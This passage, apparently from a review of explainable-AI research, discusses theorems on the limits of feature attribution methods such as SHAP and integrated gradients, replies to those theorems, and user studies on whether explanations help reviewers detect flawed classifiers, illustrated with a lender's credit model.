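Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion does not follow, because a model can be very sensitive to a feature whose attribution is zero.

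The theorem concerns the least favourable models, and attributions might still work well for typical ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined average performance. In a family of very simple curves with random coefficients, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing at finding the better direction and the features that mattered. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images. The image test was hard because it treated each pixel as a feature, and a single pixel seldom matters much.

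Several methods fall outside the theorem. A gradient correctly gives the effect of a sufficiently small change, and most attribution methods work on models that are weighted sums. A user can also query the model directly, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once the user has decided exactly what to ask. For example, scoring the applicant at incomes of 0.57 and 0.63 would immediately show that the network behaves strangely.

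### Replies to the theorems

Sarpong and Commey treat the theorem as a choice between desirable properties, and propose a useful ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, such as its baseline. The theorem covers only complete and linear methods, and only questions about how a model responds to a change, so they summarize it too broadly as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

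Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, would give up completeness. They show that if a method is complete and linear and gives zero to features the model never uses, its attributions for a smooth model equal the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, they bound the remainder by how sharply the model curves. The credit formula has no curvature, so the remainder is zero and multiplying (2, −3, 1) by (0.1, −0.3, 0) gives exactly 0.2, 0.9 and 0, as before. The network above bends sharply, and the remainder can be large.

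They build attributions from simple yes-or-no functions instead. In one version, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and all the others vary. The theorem does not apply to this method, but the same problem arises with the lender's two models. Both models give 1.20 points at an income of 0.60, so the method gives income the same attribution in both.

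*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution can fail even on simple functions if their features are correlated, and proposes giving a group of features a single score. For the applicant with both a guarantor and a home, the pair would get 0.5, although losing only one of them would change nothing. This score is clear, but the applicant can't use it to decide which of the two to keep.

Correlated features cause a different problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when several equally good models rank the features differently, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means that it orders every pair of features. Each of the lender's past customers had equal values for income and tenure, so retraining could produce a model that relies on either. A faithful ranking would change with the model, so it would not be stable. The paper suggests averaging attributions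 over many models, which leaves income and tenure tied. That tie fairly summarizes what the data support, but it doesn't describe the particular model that refused someone.

Some disagreement comes from different meanings of "relevant". *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that SHAP can give a non-zero score to an irrelevant feature and zero to a relevant one. In the paper, a feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values are enough to determine the prediction. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor or no other loan. For an applicant with a guarantor and another loan, the guarantor is enough for approval, so the other loan is irrelevant. But if all four combinations are equally common in the baseline, SHAP gives the guarantor 3/8 and the other loan −1/8. The negative score is wrong as an explanation of what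 secured this approval, though it reasonably reflects that other loans generally count against applicants.

### Do explanations help people find hidden flaws?

Even a correct explanation is of little use to an auditor who cannot use it to spot a flaw. The best-known encouraging result comes from *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing explanations and three did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25. But the flaw was easy to see once the explanation highlighted it, and the students did not have to distinguish this classifier from a sound one.

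Later studies made the task harder. Adebayo and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, found that people asked to identify defective image classifiers relied mainly on the predictions and failed to use the attributions. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), another group led by Adebayo trained models to rely on planted signals and examined whether explanations would reveal this to a user who did not know which signal to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the signal was hard to show on a heat map, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a sound model relied on the signal.

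Simpler models do not necessarily make mistakes easier to catch. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

A lender can run a similar test on its own reviewers by mixing models with a planted flaw among sound ones and giving explanations to only half the reviewers. It should count false alarms as well as flaws found. Suppose reviewers with explanations reject 8 of 10 flawed models and 7 of 10 sound ones, while those without reject 5 of the flawed models and 4 of the sound ones. The explanations have then made reviewers more suspicious but no better at telling flawed models from sound ones.
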